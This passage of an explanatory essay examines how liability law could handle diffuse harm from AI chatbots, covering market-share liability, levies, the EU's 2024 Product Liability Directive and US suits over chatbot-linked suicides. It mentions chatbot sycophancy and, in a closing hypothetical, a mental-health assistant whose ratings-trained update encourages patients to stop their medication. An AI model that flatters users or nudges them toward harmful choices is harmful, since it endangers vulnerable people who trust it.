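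Market-share liability applies when it is uncertain which company caused an injury. The leading case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not identify whose tablets her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those tablets.

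Market-share liability works less well for chatbots than for DES. A user can usually name the company but would find it harder to show that any chatbot caused the illness. Causation was easier to show for the rare vaginal cancer that first revealed the danger of DES, because that cancer is about 40 times as common among women exposed before birth. This implies a probability of nearly 98 percent that DES caused the cancer in an exposed woman who has it. Chatbots also differ from one another, but a company with 30 percent of the market would still pay 30 percent of the damages if it made its chatbot less sycophantic than its rivals' chatbots.

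### Public bodies, levies and duties of care

A government can sue over the cost to a whole population without having to establish who was harmed. A law passed in British Columbia in 2000 lets the province recover the combined cost of treating smokers without identifying individual patients. The province must still prove that a tobacco company breached a duty and that smoking can cause the disease. The court can then divide the cost among companies by market share. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2005, and in 2025 an Ontario court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement that covered claims by all the provinces and by smokers.

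Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, so the province had strong evidence of harm. A government suing over a chatbot might have an estimate of *RR* ranging from 0.95 to 1.25. It would not need to name the people harmed, but because that range includes 1, meaning no effect, it would not yet have shown that the chatbot caused harm on balance.

A levy does not require a court to find anyone at fault. Since April 2025, British gambling companies have paid between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, to fund research, prevention and treatment. A levy on chatbots could fund support for people who become dependent on them and studies that no company wants to pay for. But if the rate did not vary with measured harm, a company would save nothing by making its product safer.

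Funds that pay individuals need a list of recognisable injuries. The US vaccine compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose, presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they begin within a set time after vaccination. One of these is the bowel obstruction that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. Depression has too many possible causes to fit such a list.

A duty of care lets a regulator act before anyone proves an injury. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to assess or reduce certain risks. The European Commission used a comparable duty against TikTok Lite. These duties suit diffuse harm better than compensation claims. However, a company may try to satisfy them with paperwork alone, and fines do not compensate the people affected.

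### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Its explanatory recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so a chatbot company might argue that bad advice is only information. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial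 product can be liable for the software's defects.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates that remain within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also take into account whether a product learns after release, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

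A company can still avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect. That defence would probably fail for sycophancy, because Anthropic could already test for it in 2022. A court could consider a company's decision to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that decision would not by itself prove that the withdrawn version was defective.

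Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctions or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. In complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link can succeed by showing that it is likely.

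The provider can contest each presumption. These rules help a claimant who needs evidence from the provider's logs or who cannot explain how a neural network works. They help much less when everyone understands the evidence and the effect is small. A provider could contest a presumption of causation with a good experiment showing that 91 percent of its users' cases would have happened anyway.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim under it, though they may be under other laws. The directive also doesn't cover loneliness that falls short of a medical condition, or the loss to someone whom the hypothetical benefits adviser wrongly discourages from applying.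 ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the loss when they lose money through an AI agent.

The time limits for suing make some allowance for cumulative harm. A person has three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, restarts the ten-year period, but smaller updates do not.

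### Where the directive applies from 9 December 2026

The new rules cover only products that first reach the EU market or enter use there from 9 December 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products. A chatbot already on sale before that date would probably come under the new rules once its provider substantially modified it, but courts may have to decide which updates count as substantial.

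Governments had until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and many were late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed Austria and Bulgaria as having only drafts.

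The delays matter because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Some differences will remain even after every country complies. Finland, for example, does not let companies rely on the defence that a defect was undiscoverable.

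The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 for claims that someone was at fault in making or using AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The withdrawn directive would have helped claimants link a company's fault to an AI system's output, but they would still have had to prove that the output harmed them, so it would not have solved the problem of small effects.

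### The cases in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of many California cases that blame social media companies for addictive design. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her mental health. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

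Population studies of social media have found average effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the jury in K.G.M.'s case heard about her own history and saw the companies' internal documents. The verdict suggests that a severely affected person can win even if the average effect is small, but it is of little help to someone whose harm is as small as the average.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so the state did not have to prove how much any one child had suffered.

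Most of the chatbot cases concern deaths or severe breakdowns. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death.

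The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed that November, four of them about suicides. In such cases, chat logs can connect particular replies to a particular person, which is rarely possible with diffuse harm.

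The newest major suit concerns AI development as a whole. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

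The non-profits are asking for an injunction, not damages, so they do not have to show that a model injured a particular user. But California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, and the companies are likely to dispute that the non-profits did. Public prosecutors are exempt from this requirement. A ban on new models would not affect a sycophantic chatbot already in use.

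### Dividing responsibility for one update

Suppose a company in the EU launches a mental-health assistant in 2027, and a clinic offers it to 10,000 patients who take antidepressants. The company is the provider, the clinic is the deployer and the patients are the users. The provider then releases an update trained on users' ratings, which makes the assistant more likely to encourage patients who want to stop their medication. The provider announces the update without testing the new version's responses about medication. The clinic promised in its contract to run a set of test questions after each update, but it does not run them.

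Over the next six months, 472 patients relapse. A comparison with similar patients who kept the old version suggests that 400 would have relapsed anyway. The overall probability of causation is only 15 percent, but the logs divide the patients into two groups:

| Patients | Relapses expected | Relapses observed | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who asked about stopping their medication | 30 | 90 | 67 percent |
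| 9,700 who did not ask | 370 | 382 | 3 percent |

One of the 90, Anna, lost €30,000 in earnings and treatment costs. She has a good claim because her illness is medically recognised, she asked about stopping, and the provider controlled the update. The provider can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the clinic, but after paying her it can seek a contribution from the clinic under national law. The court might make the provider bear 80 percent because it chose the training signal, skipped the obvious test and could have restored the old version. The clinic would bear 20 percent for skipping its own test.

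No formula produces these percentages, but the facts can change them:

| Facts | Provider | Clinic | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | €24,000 | €6,000 | €0 |
| The provider made the update silently | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Anna ignored her doctor's warning to resume treatment, and the court reduces her claim by 10 percent | €21,600 | €5,400 | €3,000 |
| The update was harmless, but the clinic broke its contract by removing a safety instruction | €0 | €30,000 | €0 |

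Anna should not usually be considered at fault for following the assistant's advice, since the provider could foresee that patients would trust a product sold for their mental health. If the clinic substantially modified the assistant by removing the instruction, the clinic may itself count as the manufacturer. If the defect came from another company's model inside the assistant, Anna could sue both that company and the provider.

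Someone inside the provider also has to be responsible for the decision to release. The EU's Code of Practice offers a template, though it covers only systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Dividing responsibility this way would at least make it possible to identify the person who overruled a tester's doubts about the update.

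None of the 382 patients who relapsed without asking about medication could win a claim on these figures, though the update caused about 12 of their relapses. The clinic could not have noticed 12 relapses on top of the 370 expected without the update, because chance often produces a difference that large. If 1,000 similar clinics used the assistant, there would be about 12,000 extra relapses, costing €360 million at €30,000 each. The provider should have the main duty to look for such an effect because it is the only party with data from every clinic. But it would owe these patients nothing under the directive, so it would have little financial reason to look without a regulator's fine or a levy tied to measured harm.
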